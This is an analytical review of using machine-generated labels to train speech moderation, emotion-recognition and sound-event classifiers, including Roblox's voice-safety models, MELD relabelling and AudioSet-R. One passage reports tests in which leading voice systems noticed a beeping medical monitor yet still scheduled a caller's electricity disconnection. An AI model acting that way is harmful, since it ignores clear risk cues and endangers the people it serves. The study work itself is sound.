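Ye, Yu and colleagues at TikTok made a more direct comparison in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026). They replaced the transcript in a moderation model with the recording and kept the other inputs the same. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, rose from 0.447 to 0.554 for sexual content and from 0.559 to 0.580 for violence. Changing the input accounted for 0.041 and 0.003 of these gains, and the rest came when they retrained the whole model. The gain for violence is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Ye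 and colleagues caution that the recording may have helped by avoiding transcription errors rather than by conveying tone of voice.

It is hard to say how much abuse a transcript would miss in ordinary chat. *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues) presents a dataset in which 6,728 of the 16,232 toxic clips are toxic only in tone, so even a perfect annotator working from transcripts would miss 41%. The share in ordinary chat may differ, because the dataset deliberately includes such clips, many of them made with synthetic voices, and counts sarcasm and horror as toxic. An MLLM given the audio would not necessarily catch them either, because these models do not always take tone into account, as the next section discusses.

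### Machine labels first, human labels second

Roblox trained version 1 on machine labels alone. It trained version 2, described in its *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model*, on machine labels first and then on human ones. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages and Sharper Detection* gives the figures for version 3. The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning the classifier wrongly flags one harmless clip in 100.

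| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 2 (2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-labelled hours | about 2,400 | over 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Human-labelled hours | none | not published | 29,000 |
| Parameters | 94.6 million | 120.2 million | 320 million |
| Languages | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Recall | 30.9% (English) | 59.1% (English) | 61% (all languages, weighted by use) |

The 61% is not comparable with the two English figures. On English alone, Roblox reports 67.9% for version 3.

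Roblox added human labels because transcripts and a text classifier cannot fully capture the nuances of voice chat. These labels were meant to adjust the model's boundary between acceptable and unacceptable speech and make it respond better to expressions specific to voice chat. Because the model trains on them last, they can correct tendencies it learned from the much larger machine-labelled set. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the same order, machine labels first and then human labels, for training document search, as an alternative to mixing the two.

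Recall nearly doubled between versions 1 and 2, but the gain can't be attributed entirely to the human labels. Version 2 also had about 40 times as much machine-labelled speech and a larger model with a different structure, and Roblox trained it to imitate a still larger one. Changes to training can improve a model even when the labels stay the same. For example, Liu and colleagues raised their student model's mean average precision from 58.2% to 62.8% by training it to match a text model's representation of each transcript. Roblox could have shown what the human-labelled stage added by publishing version 2's scores before and after it.

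In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of comparison that Roblox's releases lack. They trained the same four student models to recognise tweets about specific cyber threats, using 1,497 human labels, 11,451 labels from the open language model Llama 3.3, or both sets combined. One student, CTI-BERT, reached an F1 of 95.4% with the human labels and 92.4% with the same number of machine labels. Using all the machine labels, nearly eight times as many, raised its F1 to 93.1%, still below the score with human labels.

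All four students scored higher when trained on human and machine labels together than on machine labels alone, though the difference was negligible for CTI-BERT. For three of the four, adding thousands of machine labels to a good human set slightly lowered the score compared with using the human labels alone. Training in stages might avoid this, but Kurniawan and colleagues did not test it. Their test also favoured the human labels somewhat, because the same two annotators labelled the training and test tweets, and the dataset left out every tweet on which they disagreed.

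### Labels made under an old policy

Labels can become wrong when a platform changes its rules. For example, version 1 had a single category for dating and sexting, while version 2 has separate categories for sexual content and for dating and romance. An old label of "dating and sexting" does not show which of the new categories applies.

To keep clips labelled under an old policy usable, Roblox gave the model a separate output layer for that policy. The model has a shared body, which turns sound into features, and small output layers, which turn the features into scores. The old clips don't train the output layer for the current policy, but they do train the shared body, so they can still help the model with accents, slang and background noise. Yuan and Rizoiu (2025) use a similar method to train one model on datasets that define hate speech differently.

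This probably matters most for human labels, because people would have to listen to the recordings again to redo the labels. Redoing machine labels only requires running an updated text filter over stored transcripts.

Policy changes also make the versions harder to compare. If Roblox scored version 1 against test labels made under newer rules, some answers counted as mistakes would be correct under the rules version 1 was trained on. The recall figures count all kinds of violation together, which reduces this problem but does not remove it where the rules became stricter or looser.

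### Why rare violations produce many false alarms

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but most chat is harmless, so 1% of it is a lot of clips. The share of flags that are right is:

precision = (v × recall) / (v × recall + (1 − v) × false-positive rate)

where v is the share of clips that contain a violation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clips do. With version 2's recall of 59.1%, the classifier finds about 59 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless clips, so only 59 of 158 flags, or 37%, are right. The table shows how precision changes with v if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

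| Clips with a violation | Version 1 flags that are right | Version 2 flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57% | 98% | 99% |
| 3% | 49% | 65% |
| 1% | 24% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% |

The top row shows the mix that Roblox used to test version 1 in 2024. The model had an average precision of 94.48% on 9,795 human-labelled clips, 57% of which were violations. Such a high share of violations raises precision, as in the balanced gold set discussed earlier, so the result is consistent with the 30.9% recall that Roblox published a year later. Roblox warned that the result would not carry over directly to ordinary chat.

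The real share of violations in English voice chat may be nearer 3%. Roblox tested version 2 on clips it describes as similar to its normal traffic, and reported a precision of 63.9% and a recall of 58.2%, slightly below the figure in its announcement. With the 1% false-positive rate, these results imply that about 3% of the clips were violations. Even at that rate, more than a third of the flags would be wrong. A million minutes of speech, cut into 15-second clips, would produce nearly 40,000 false alarms.

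A platform can raise the threshold for a flag, and Roblox started with conservative thresholds when it first sent warnings to players. A higher threshold also lowers recall. If one clip in 100 is a violation, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, with no loss of recall, for 90% of flags to be right.

Rarity affects training labels in the same way. For a category found in one clip in 1,000, about 94% of the labels given by an annotator with version 2's error rates would be wrong. Roblox merged some violations, such as references to self-harm or drugs, into "other" for version 1 because it had so few examples of them. For version 2 it sampled abusive speech more often than harmless speech, which gave the model more examples of rare violations.

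In Liu and colleagues' English training data, the pipeline labelled 1,560 of the 4,080 hours as "other", a large share for a group of rare violations. The selection of clips might explain this, or the pipeline might have applied the label too freely. The human-labelled test set did not include this category, so the test could not show which. Checking some clips from each rare category by hand would have helped.

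### Differences between languages

Version 3's recall varies widely by language, from 29.5% in Czech to 75.2% in Polish, at the same false-positive rate of 1%. Poor machine labels could be one cause, since both the speech recogniser and the text filter may work less well in some languages. But the test sets also differ. Rearranging the precision formula gives the share of violations in each:

v / (1 − v) = (false-positive rate × precision) / ((1 − precision) × recall)

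For English, with a precision of 68.5% and a recall of 67.9%, v comes to about 3%. For Czech it is 6.5%, and for Polish about 20%. The higher share of violations in Polish suggests that Roblox collected those clips differently, though it does not raise recall by itself. If the Polish clips contain more swearing and less bullying than the Czech ones, for example, their violations would be easier to find.

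Transcription errors alone probably do not explain the pattern. Ye and colleagues measured them for three models in 18 languages, and all three made fewer errors in Russian than in Filipino, the standard form of Tagalog. Yet version 3's recall is lower in Russian (37.7%) than in Tagalog (67.5%). This is only weak evidence, because the three models may not be the ones Roblox used and read speech is easier to transcribe than game chat. To find out whether the labels are worse in Czech, Roblox would need people to label a sample of the machine-labelled training clips in each language.

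The same uncertainty affects the comparison with version 2. Roblox reports that recall rose by 14% across version 2's eight languages, weighted by how much players use each one. But the figures published with the two models show a rise only in English, from 58.2% to 67.9%. Recall is lower in the other seven languages, including German (from 74.1% to 67.4%) and Japanese (from 57.7% to 49.5%). The weighted rise could still be 14% if English makes up about 90% of the chat in these languages, which would also fit the 5% rise in precision that Roblox reports. Either version 3 is worse in seven languages despite much more training data, or Roblox tested the two versions on different clips.

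## Emotion labels for speech

In 2025, emotion labels that GPT-4o made without the audio appeared to be better than the human labels they replaced. This is surprising because labelling from words alone, as Roblox did for voice chat, ought to work even less well for emotion.

The human labels come from MELD, a collection of about 13,000 lines from the American sitcom "Friends". Crowd workers had labelled an earlier version from the transcripts. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) had three graduate students relabel the lines after watching the clips. Each student chose anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral, and the majority choice became the label. The label for "This guy fell asleep!" changed to anger once the annotators could see the speaker's face and hear his raised pitch.

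The students still disagreed a lot, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.34 for the crowd workers. Poria and colleagues credit the video for the improvement, though they also changed the annotators and the list of labels. Given how often each emotion occurs in MELD, a kappa of 0.43 means that two of the students disagreed on roughly 40% of the lines. For "Or, call an ambulance", the three chose anger, surprise and neutral. Poria and colleagues removed 89 lines on which no two students agreed.

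### Relabelling "Friends" from the script

In *MELT*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o relabel 8,821 of these lines. They left out clips shorter than a second and characters without a proper name, such as "Receptionist". For each line, the prompt gave the speaker, season, episode and words, and asked GPT-4o to describe how the voice might sound, including its emotion, loudness and pitch. The prompt did not include the rest of the scene, so the model had to infer or recall it. The relabeling cost at most $10, or about a tenth of a cent per line.

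GPT-4o changed 46.4% of the labels in MELD's training set and 47.5% in its test set, only slightly more than the roughly 40% on which two of the human annotators would have differed. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and MELD, calculated from the published label totals, is about 0.39 for the training set. This is close to the 0.43 among the human annotators, but the comparison favours GPT-4o a little because MELD's majority labels are easier to match than one person's.

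The totals for the 7,024 training lines show how the mix changed:

| Label | MELD (people) | MELT (GPT-4o) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 3,172 | 2,519 |
| Joy | 1,244 | 1,578 |
| Anger | 852 | 464 |
| Surprise | 763 | 1,209 |
| Sadness | 570 | 363 |
| Disgust | 215 | 473 |
| Fear | 208 | 418 |

When GPT-4o changed a label of sadness or fear, it mostly chose "neutral". Jing and colleagues note that the speakers in these clips often sound subdued. Labelling from text would produce this kind of systematic error, because someone who mumbles bad news may sound sad while the words read like a plain statement. The number of lines labelled as fear still doubled, because GPT-4o moved more lines into fear than out of it. A student model trained on MELT therefore gets twice as many examples of fear, at least half of which people had labelled as something else.

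### Whether the new labels are better

Jing and colleagues asked 20 people to watch clips and choose between the two labels without knowing where each came from. Overall, the viewers preferred GPT-4o's labels, by more than 70% for anger and surprise. They showed no such preference for fear and sadness, the two emotions that GPT-4o had often changed to neutral.

A choice between two labels does not measure accuracy. If a character is embarrassed, "joy" and "sadness" may both be wrong, but the viewer still has to pick one. The test also cannot detect errors on lines where both sets have the same wrong label.

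The stronger evidence comes from student models. Jing and colleagues trained four speech models on the same recordings, once with each set of labels, and tested them on four other collections of acted speech. The table gives their average recall, which counts every emotion equally, with the score for GPT-4o's labels first in each pair.

| Student model | IEMOCAP (4 emotions) | TESS (7) | RAVDESS (7) | CREMA-D (6) |
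| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 0.381 / 0.357 | 0.341 / 0.286 | 0.284 / 0.228 | 0.279 / 0.275 |
| wav2vec 2.0, tuned on emotional speech | 0.499 / 0.435 | 0.295 / 0.294 | 0.275 / 0.229 | 0.233 / 0.202 |
| HuBERT Base | 0.368 / 0.330 | 0.311 / 0.251 | 0.301 / 0.243 | 0.242 / 0.238 |
| WavLM Base+ | 0.457 / 0.419 | 0.311 / 0.311 | 0.324 / 0.283 | 0.314 / 0.307 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

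The student models trained on GPT-4o's labels did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other. GPT-4o had no part in labelling the test sets, so this is a real downstream evaluation and decent evidence that the cheap labels are at least as useful for training. However, five of the 16 gaps are below one point, and identical training runs in the Tamil project differed by almost one point.

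Some of the gain may also come from the mix of labels rather than their accuracy. People labelled 45% of the training lines neutral, while GPT-4o labelled 36% neutral. A student that defaults to "neutral" will score badly on average recall when neutral is just one of seven emotions. Jing and colleagues could have checked this by training on the same number of examples of each emotion from both sets. None of the students performed well, and those trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 0.28 to 0.34 on the seven-emotion tests, where guessing would score 0.14.

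"Friends" is also famous, so GPT-4o's training data probably included scripts, episode summaries and fan discussions, and perhaps MELD's own published labels. Jing and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4o's knowledge of the show. The model would have no such background knowledge of a customer's call to an insurance company.

A study of piano music suggests how much written background can help. In *Exploring the Feasibility of LLMs for Automated Music Emotion Annotation*, Yang, McCormack and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label classical pieces as pleasant or unpleasant and as calm or energetic, without the music. Given only the title and composer, it matched the majority of three experts on 57% of the pieces, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Adding web text about the composer, style and history raised this to 71%. The individual experts matched the majority on 81% to 87% of the pieces,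 partly because each expert's own vote counted toward it.

GPT-4o's guesses about the voices in "Friends" show the limits of such knowledge. Jing and colleagues sorted the recordings into low, medium and high pitch and loudness, with 40% in the middle group. GPT-4o was right about pitch for 52% to 55% of the lines, probably in part because it knew which characters were men. It was right about loudness for 44% to 45%, barely better than answering "medium" every time.

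### Words and voice in models that receive the recording

An MLLM that receives the recording could avoid these problems if it made use of the voice. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built the LISTEN benchmark to test this. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of clip:

- Neutral words (3,428 questions): actors say sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones.
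- Matching words and voice (3,155): both express the same emotion.
- Conflicting words and voice (381): mostly sarcastic lines from television.
- No words (975): laughs, sighs and similar sounds.

Each model answered from the transcript, from the recording, and from both, except for the wordless clips. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The second column shows what a labeller would score by always choosing the most common answer.

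| Clip and input | Most common answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni | Baichuan-Omni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral words: transcript | 100 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.2 |
| Neutral words: recording | 16.9 | 34.9 | 25.6 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| Neutral words: both | 16.9 | 41.7 | 24.6 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 15.2 |
| Matching: transcript | 26.5 | 38.8 | 36.6 | 38.7 | 36.4 | 31.0 |
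| Matching: recording | 26.5 | 37.6 | 30.7 | 42.4 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Matching: both | 26.5 | 40.2 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| Conflicting: transcript | 39.0 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 34.6 | 34.0 | 31.0 |
| Conflicting: recording | 39.0 | 36.9 | 35.8 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 36.0 |
| Conflicting: both | 39.0 | 42.6 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 36.0 |
| No words: recording | 32.6 | 15.7 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 22.7 | 22.7 |

The clips with neutral words are the clearest test because only the voice carries the emotion. The models mostly gave the correct answer when they had only the transcript, which is always "neutral" for these clips. With the recording, the correct answer is the actor's emotion, and the best model identified it only 35% of the time. Four of the five models did better than they would have by always giving the most common answer, so they used the voice to some extent, but Chen and colleagues found that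 the models still chose "neutral" far too often.

Adding the transcript to the recording did not reliably help. On the same clips, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 34.9% to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34.0% to 19.8%, perhaps because the neutral meaning of the words then had more influence on Qwen2.5-Omni's labels. Developers who have both should test whether including the transcript improves the labels from their model.

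When the voice matched the words, it added little. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8% from the transcript alone and 40.2% with the recording as well. On the conflicting clips, no model clearly did better than always choosing the most common answer, which would score 39.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.6%, but the margin of error is about five points or more with at most 381 questions. The models often noticed the sarcasm, but they labelled most of it "ridicule" or "frustration", whatever the emotion behind it. On laughs and sighs, every model did worse than always choosing the most common answer.

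Ignoring the voice does not explain all of these low scores. The possible answers included close pairs such as happiness and excitement, or anger and frustration. Some of the matching clips also came from MELD, so a model could lose points on lines where the human annotators had disagreed.

*Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5, which is newer than the 2025 models above, on MELD and on acted sentences written to express an emotion. On the acted sentences, adding the recording to the transcript raised accuracy from 85% to 87% with a short prompt, and from 81% to 91% with a longer prompt that included a rule for conflicts between words and voice. On MELD, adding the recording lowered accuracy from 60% to 58% with the short prompt and from 61% to 54% with the long one.

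The MELD comparison put the recordings at some disadvantage. Jing and Laban left out 536 lines, such as "Okay" and "What?", because none of their words appeared in an emotion dictionary, and the voice should help most with lines like these. The human annotators had also seen the speakers' faces, so some of their labels may depend on facial expressions that an audio recording can't capture. Even so, a developer who labelled the lines they did test from the recordings would have paid more for slightly worse labels.

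Jing and Laban also measured how far apart the words and voice were in each clip, using scales for pleasantness, energy and dominance. When that distance rose by one standard deviation, the odds that gpt-audio-1.5 made a mistake with the recording rose by 15% on MELD and 25% on the acted sentences. The effect is modest but useful, since a developer can calculate the distance without human labels. Another model, GLM-4-Voice, changed more than a third of its answers on the acted sentences when it received the recordings but did not become more accurate, so a change in the answers does not show that the voice is helping.

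Other tests suggest that models often detect more in a voice than they use in their answers. In *DEAF* (2026), models frequently scored above 60% on a measure of sensitivity to sound but below 20% when text contradicted the sound. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) found that a written note such as "with anger" beside the transcript changed models' answers more than the angry voice did.

Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested 28 systems on simulated calls in which the sound changed but the words did not. After a correction for guessing, the leading systems recognised 77% of the cues in the audio, compared with 79% for human volunteers. But when a cue called for caution, the four leading systems still carried out the caller's routine request 34% of the time. For example, when a caller asked to disconnect the electricity while a medical monitor beeped in the background,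 all four identified the monitor, but three still scheduled the disconnection.

These systems were choosing actions rather than labels, but annotators could have the same problem. "Does the speaker sound upset?" is about the voice, while "Is this customer satisfied?" requires the model to weigh the voice against the words. On emotional calls, the four leading systems beat a words-only pipeline by 33 points when the instructions stated the relevant rule, and had no advantage when the rule was missing. This is a good reason for a codebook to state which should count when words and voice conflict. Any such rule needs testing on gold labels, though, because a prompt with one helped gpt-audio-1.5 on acted sentences and hurt it on "Friends". Mangla's calls also used mostly synthetic voices, and a Gemini model approved most of the clips, although it agreed with people on only a third of the clips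 both had judged.

### Stress and pauses

Labelling prosody, the stress, rhythm and intonation of speech, requires the audio as well as the words. In *Diagnose, Then Refine*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed prosody labels to train a speech synthesiser that corrects misplaced stress and pauses. They made a flat synthetic version of each expressive recording, with the same words and a copy of the speaker's voice. A model then compared the two versions and listed the words with added stress and the places with added pauses in the original recording.

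To choose the annotator, Song and colleagues had professionals label 200 such pairs and compared five models with them. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at both tasks:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Recall | F1 | Precision, calculated from these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stress | 0.884 | 0.673 | 0.54 |
| Pauses | 0.697 | 0.532 | 0.43 |

More than half of the pauses it marked were ones the professionals had not marked. Some may have been real but minor, because the professionals labelled only prominent pauses. Gemini 3 Flash found nearly as many of the stressed words, with a recall of 0.861, but its precision was only about 0.39.

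The same models looked better in a less strict test. Six listeners rated how well each model's description of faults in synthetic speech matched their own judgement, and gave Gemini 3 Pro 3.3 to 3.4 out of 4. The listeners gave their ratings after seeing the description, so this test is less informative than the comparison with independently made labels.

Song and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro's labels for about 42,000 training examples, but only as weak supervision (labels known to contain many errors but useful in bulk). Like Roblox, they relied on people for the final evaluation.

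Models may detect emphasis more easily when comparing different sentences than when comparing two versions of the same sentence. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged emphasis correctly in 43.5% of pairs with identical words and 56.4% of pairs with different words. Different sentences also differ in their overall rhythm and intonation, which gives the model more cues. However, the models judged overall speaking style, such as whispering, much better when the words were identical.

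### Expert listeners and missing answers

Most emotional speech recordings so far are labeled with one of about seven emotions. *EMONET-VOICE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses 40, including embarrassment, fatigue and concentration. Its 12,600 clips, in four languages, use synthetic voices, partly because asking real people to record shame or sexual desire would raise privacy problems. The expert raters were six people with psychology degrees. At least two of them heard each clip and rated whether one given emotion was absent, weak or strong.

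Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the experts', and GPT-4o Audio's had 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. On a scale from 0 to 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings differed from the experts' by 3 points on average. All the models did best on emotions with an obvious sound, such as teasing and anger, and had almost no success with concentration and emotional numbness.

The experts hardly agreed with each other either. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently raters' scores rise and fall together, was only 0.14, and the highest value for any emotion was 0.27, for embarrassment. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of such fine distinctions. That is plausible, but the low agreement also makes a model's low score on these labels weak evidence that the model is wrong.

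The student model's ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the experts', compared with 0.35 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that labelled its training data. Gemini had rated all 40 emotions in more than 4,500 hours of synthetic speech and about as much speech from online videos. A student can do better than its annotator when many of the annotator's errors are random rather than systematic. This student also had an advantage because the test clips came from the same synthetic collection as much of its training audio.

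GPT-4o Audio returned nothing usable for 2,100 of the 12,600 clips, though another table in the same paper puts its refusals at 27.59%, which would be about 3,500. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute the missing results to safety restrictions on sensitive content such as intoxication, but the pattern looks more like a software fault than a series of refusals. The seven emotions without a score for this model include gratitude, hope and surprise, while sexual lust has one. All seven have a slash in their category name, as in "Thankfulness/Gratitude", and at the 300 clips per emotion listed in the appendix, they account for exactly 2,100 clips.

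Either cause would damage a training set in the same way. If a developer drops the clips without an answer, the student model gets no examples of gratitude, though the total number of labels still looks adequate. Counting the missing answers by category would reveal the gap and takes only a minute.

### Disagreement among listeners

Low agreement among people may come from careless labelling or from ambiguity in the clip itself. If three of five listeners hear sadness and two hear no particular emotion, a single label of "sadness" discards the information about the clip contained in that split.

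Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested whether language models reproduce such splits. They used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people using 28 categories. Four models labelled each comment 40 times, at several temperatures (the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary). Inoshita and colleagues then compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of the human labels, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

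The large models had a divergence of 0.45 to 0.59 and were only slightly more uncertain about comments that divided people (correlations of 0.20 to 0.24). A much smaller model trained on the human labels did better on both measures (0.30 and 0.47), though its training data may have included some of the test comments. The paper's title slightly overstates how well the large models did, since their divergence was 0.31 to 0.56 even on comments where every annotator agreed.

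The models did best on emotions that people tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love, and worst on ones that depend on context, such as approval and realisation. Inoshita and colleagues advise developers to calculate the correlation between human and model labels for each emotion, and to use a model only with human validation where the correlation is below 0.3. By that rule, GPT-5.4-mini would need human checks for 16 of the 28 categories.

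In the piano study, GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on how far the experts agreed. It matched the majority label on 85.3% of the pieces where all three experts agreed and 53.7% of those where only two did. Yang and colleagues calculated a second score that gives half credit for matching the third expert. That score implies that about 60 of GPT-4o's 81 misses on the divided pieces matched the third expert's label, although the text of the paper reports that none did.

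A student model trained on one label per clip may lose this information, depending on how the label was chosen. Training usually minimises cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ (share of labels for each emotion × log of the student's probability for it)

Over many similar clips, the student's loss is lowest when its probability for each emotion equals that emotion's share of the training labels. Suppose 60% of listeners would hear sadness in a certain kind of clip and 40% would hear a neutral voice. The table shows what the student would learn.

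| Source of the label for each clip | Probability of sadness the student learns |
| --- | --- |
| All listeners' answers, as shares | 60% |
| One listener, chosen at random | 60% |
| Majority of three listeners | 65% |
| A model that always picks the likelier emotion | 100% |

One label per clip is therefore enough in principle if the labels vary from clip to clip as people's answers do. An MLLM's labels may vary much less. In the piano study, with the temperature at zero, GPT-4o's label stayed the same across all three runs for 385 of 400 pieces. Raising the temperature produces more variety, but Inoshita and colleagues found that it does not match the variety among people.

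Accuracy would not reveal the problem, because all four students in the table would predict "sadness" and get the same score against a majority label. The difference appears when a product uses the probabilities. A call centre that transfers callers to a person only when the software gives distress a probability of at least 90% would transfer all of these callers with the last student and none with the others. A monthly report based on the last student's labels would count all of these calls as sad, when listeners would have heard sadness only 60% of the time.

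## Sound labels checked by other models

Human checks can cost several times as much as the machine labels, so some developers have a second model check the labels instead. Two projects that label everyday sounds, such as sirens and birdsong, did this. One used almost no human checks, and in the other a person relabelled the clips with the worst scores.

### Missing labels in AudioSet

AudioSet is a collection of ten-second excerpts from YouTube videos that Google released in 2017. It now has 2.1 million clips and 527 categories, according to Google Research. As Gemmeke, Ellis and colleagues explain in *Audio Set*, software suggested labels for each clip, mainly from information about the video such as its title. Raters then watched the clip and marked each suggested label as present, not present or unsure. If the first two raters disagreed, a third cast the deciding vote. The raters were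 unanimous in 76.2% of votes.

Google released only the "present" labels. If a clip has no "siren" label, it may contain no siren, or the software may never have suggested that label. *PSLA* (2021), a paper on training sound classifiers, reports that 947,009 clips have the label "Speech", but only 3.7% of them also have a label for male, female or child speech.

Google's quality check of AudioSet could find wrong labels but not missing ones. For a given label, the team checked ten clips that already had it (Ellis, 2017, *Announcing AudioSet*). "Female speech" and "Child speech" both scored 100%. *FSD50K* (2020), which describes a similar collection, reports both kinds of error for 11,847 clips. In that set, 94.3% of the labels were right, but 50.9% of the clips lacked at least one label that applied.

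### Three models in a row

Su, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AudioSet-R*, relabelled AudioSet's test set and its smaller, balanced training set with a chain of three models.

First, Qwen-Audio, an open model that accepts sound, describes the clip in at most 50 words. It then gets a second prompt about the speaker's emotion, gender and language if there is a voice, and a third about the genre and instruments if there is music. Qwen-Audio can miss a faint sound, which the later models cannot restore because they receive only text. It can also describe something wrongly. *AudioSetCaps* (2024), which uses a similar chain to write captions, gives the example of a clip with speech and a sewing machine. Qwen-Audio got part of the description wrong when a single prompt covered everything, but got it right when the questions came separately.

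Next, the text model Mistral predicts labels from the description. It may add a sound that usually goes with the scene, such as a car horn on a busy street. The prompt limits the number of labels based on AudioSet's average of about 2.5 per clip. But that average comes from the incomplete labels the project was meant to fix, so the limit could exclude some correct labels.

Finally, DeepSeek R1 maps Mistral's labels onto the 527 categories, using exact matches, similar wording and synonyms. Words with two meanings can cause errors at this step, as they did even for people who could hear the clips. Ellis reports that raters used "Dribble", meant for an uneven flow of water, to label basketballs, and "Roll", meant for a rolling object, to label drum rolls.

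Su and colleagues noticed that some of the mapped labels did not fit the sound, so they added a filter. It uses CLAP, a model that measures how well a text fits a sound, and removes labels with low scores. The filter cannot add missing labels.

Errors compound in such a chain. If each of the three models passed on 90% of the correct labels and the filter kept 95% of those, 69% would remain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95). These percentages are invented, because Su and colleagues did not measure each stage's error rate.

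### Better labels or just more consistent ones

Su and colleagues trained five classifiers on the old and new labels and tested each on both sets of test labels. The table gives the mean average precision.

| Classifier | Old training, old test | New training, old test | Old training, new test | New training, new test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSAST | 0.253 | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.299 |
| AudioMAE | 0.341 | 0.292 | 0.312 | 0.343 |
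| AST | 0.098 | 0.094 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| CNN6 | 0.253 | 0.214 | 0.231 | 0.262 |
| CNN14 | 0.263 | 0.223 | 0.234 | 0.269 |

On the original test labels, which people had confirmed, all five classifiers did worse after training on the new labels. The paper compares the first column with the last, where all five improve, though AudioMAE gains only 0.002, but this comparison changes the test labels as well as the training labels.

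Su and colleagues blame the original test labels, since a classifier loses points for correctly detecting a siren that was never labelled. This is plausible because AudioSet lacks many labels. But consistent errors in the new labels would produce the same pattern, because the chain labelled both the training and test clips, as Gemini did in the Tamil project.

*PSLA* describes an earlier attempt to fill in AudioSet's labels that was tested better. A classifier trained on AudioSet added labels that were broader or narrower versions of existing ones, such as "Male speech" for a clip labelled "Speech". Lowering the threshold added more labels. The researchers tested student models on AudioSet and on two separate human-labelled collections, FSD50K and ESC-50. The table shows the change in scores from training on the original labels.

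| Labels added | Original AudioSet test | AudioSet test relabelled the same way | FSD50K | ESC-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11.1% | −0.001 | +0.002 | +0.010 | +0.019 |
| 37.3% | −0.010 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.015 |
| 77.7% | −0.030 | +0.019 | +0.010 | +0.002 |
| 111.9% | −0.046 | +0.026 | +0.001 | −0.005 |

Every row shows the same pattern as AudioSet-R, with a loss on the original test and a gain on the relabelled one. The new labels also helped on the separate collections in the first two rows, but not in the last, even though it had the largest gain on the relabelled test. AudioSet-R's results therefore don't show whether its new labels would help on other collections, and a test on FSD50K would have helped to find out.

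Human checking in AudioSet-R was minimal. Experts listened to some randomly chosen clips of human sounds and musical instruments and wrote down the correct labels. Su and colleagues used these labels to compare descriptions made with three prompts to those made with one, and found fewer errors with three. They don't report the number of clips or an error rate, and the comparison does not show whether the new labels are better than AudioSet's own. They also cite the higher number of labels per clip as a sign of quality, but wrong labels would raise that number too.

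### How CLAP scores a label

One part of a CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining) model turns a sound into a list of numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. Training makes each clip's list similar to the list for its own text and different from the lists for the other texts in the same batch. *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAION-CLAP, a widely used version that uses lists of 512 numbers.

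The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

score = (a · t) / (|a| × |t|)

Here a · t is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the sound's list and the text's list, and |a| and |t| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Scores range from −1 to 1. They are not probabilities, so a score of 0.6 does not mean the label has a 60% chance of being right.

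LAION-CLAP's scores match human judgement only loosely. Takano, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Human-CLAP*, compared the scores with listeners' ratings of 2,405 pairs of sounds and texts and found a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order. They then trained the model further on 1,925 pairs that people had rated. The resulting model, Human-CLAP, reached a correlation of up to 0.46. On real recordings, as opposed to computer-generated sounds, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.36.

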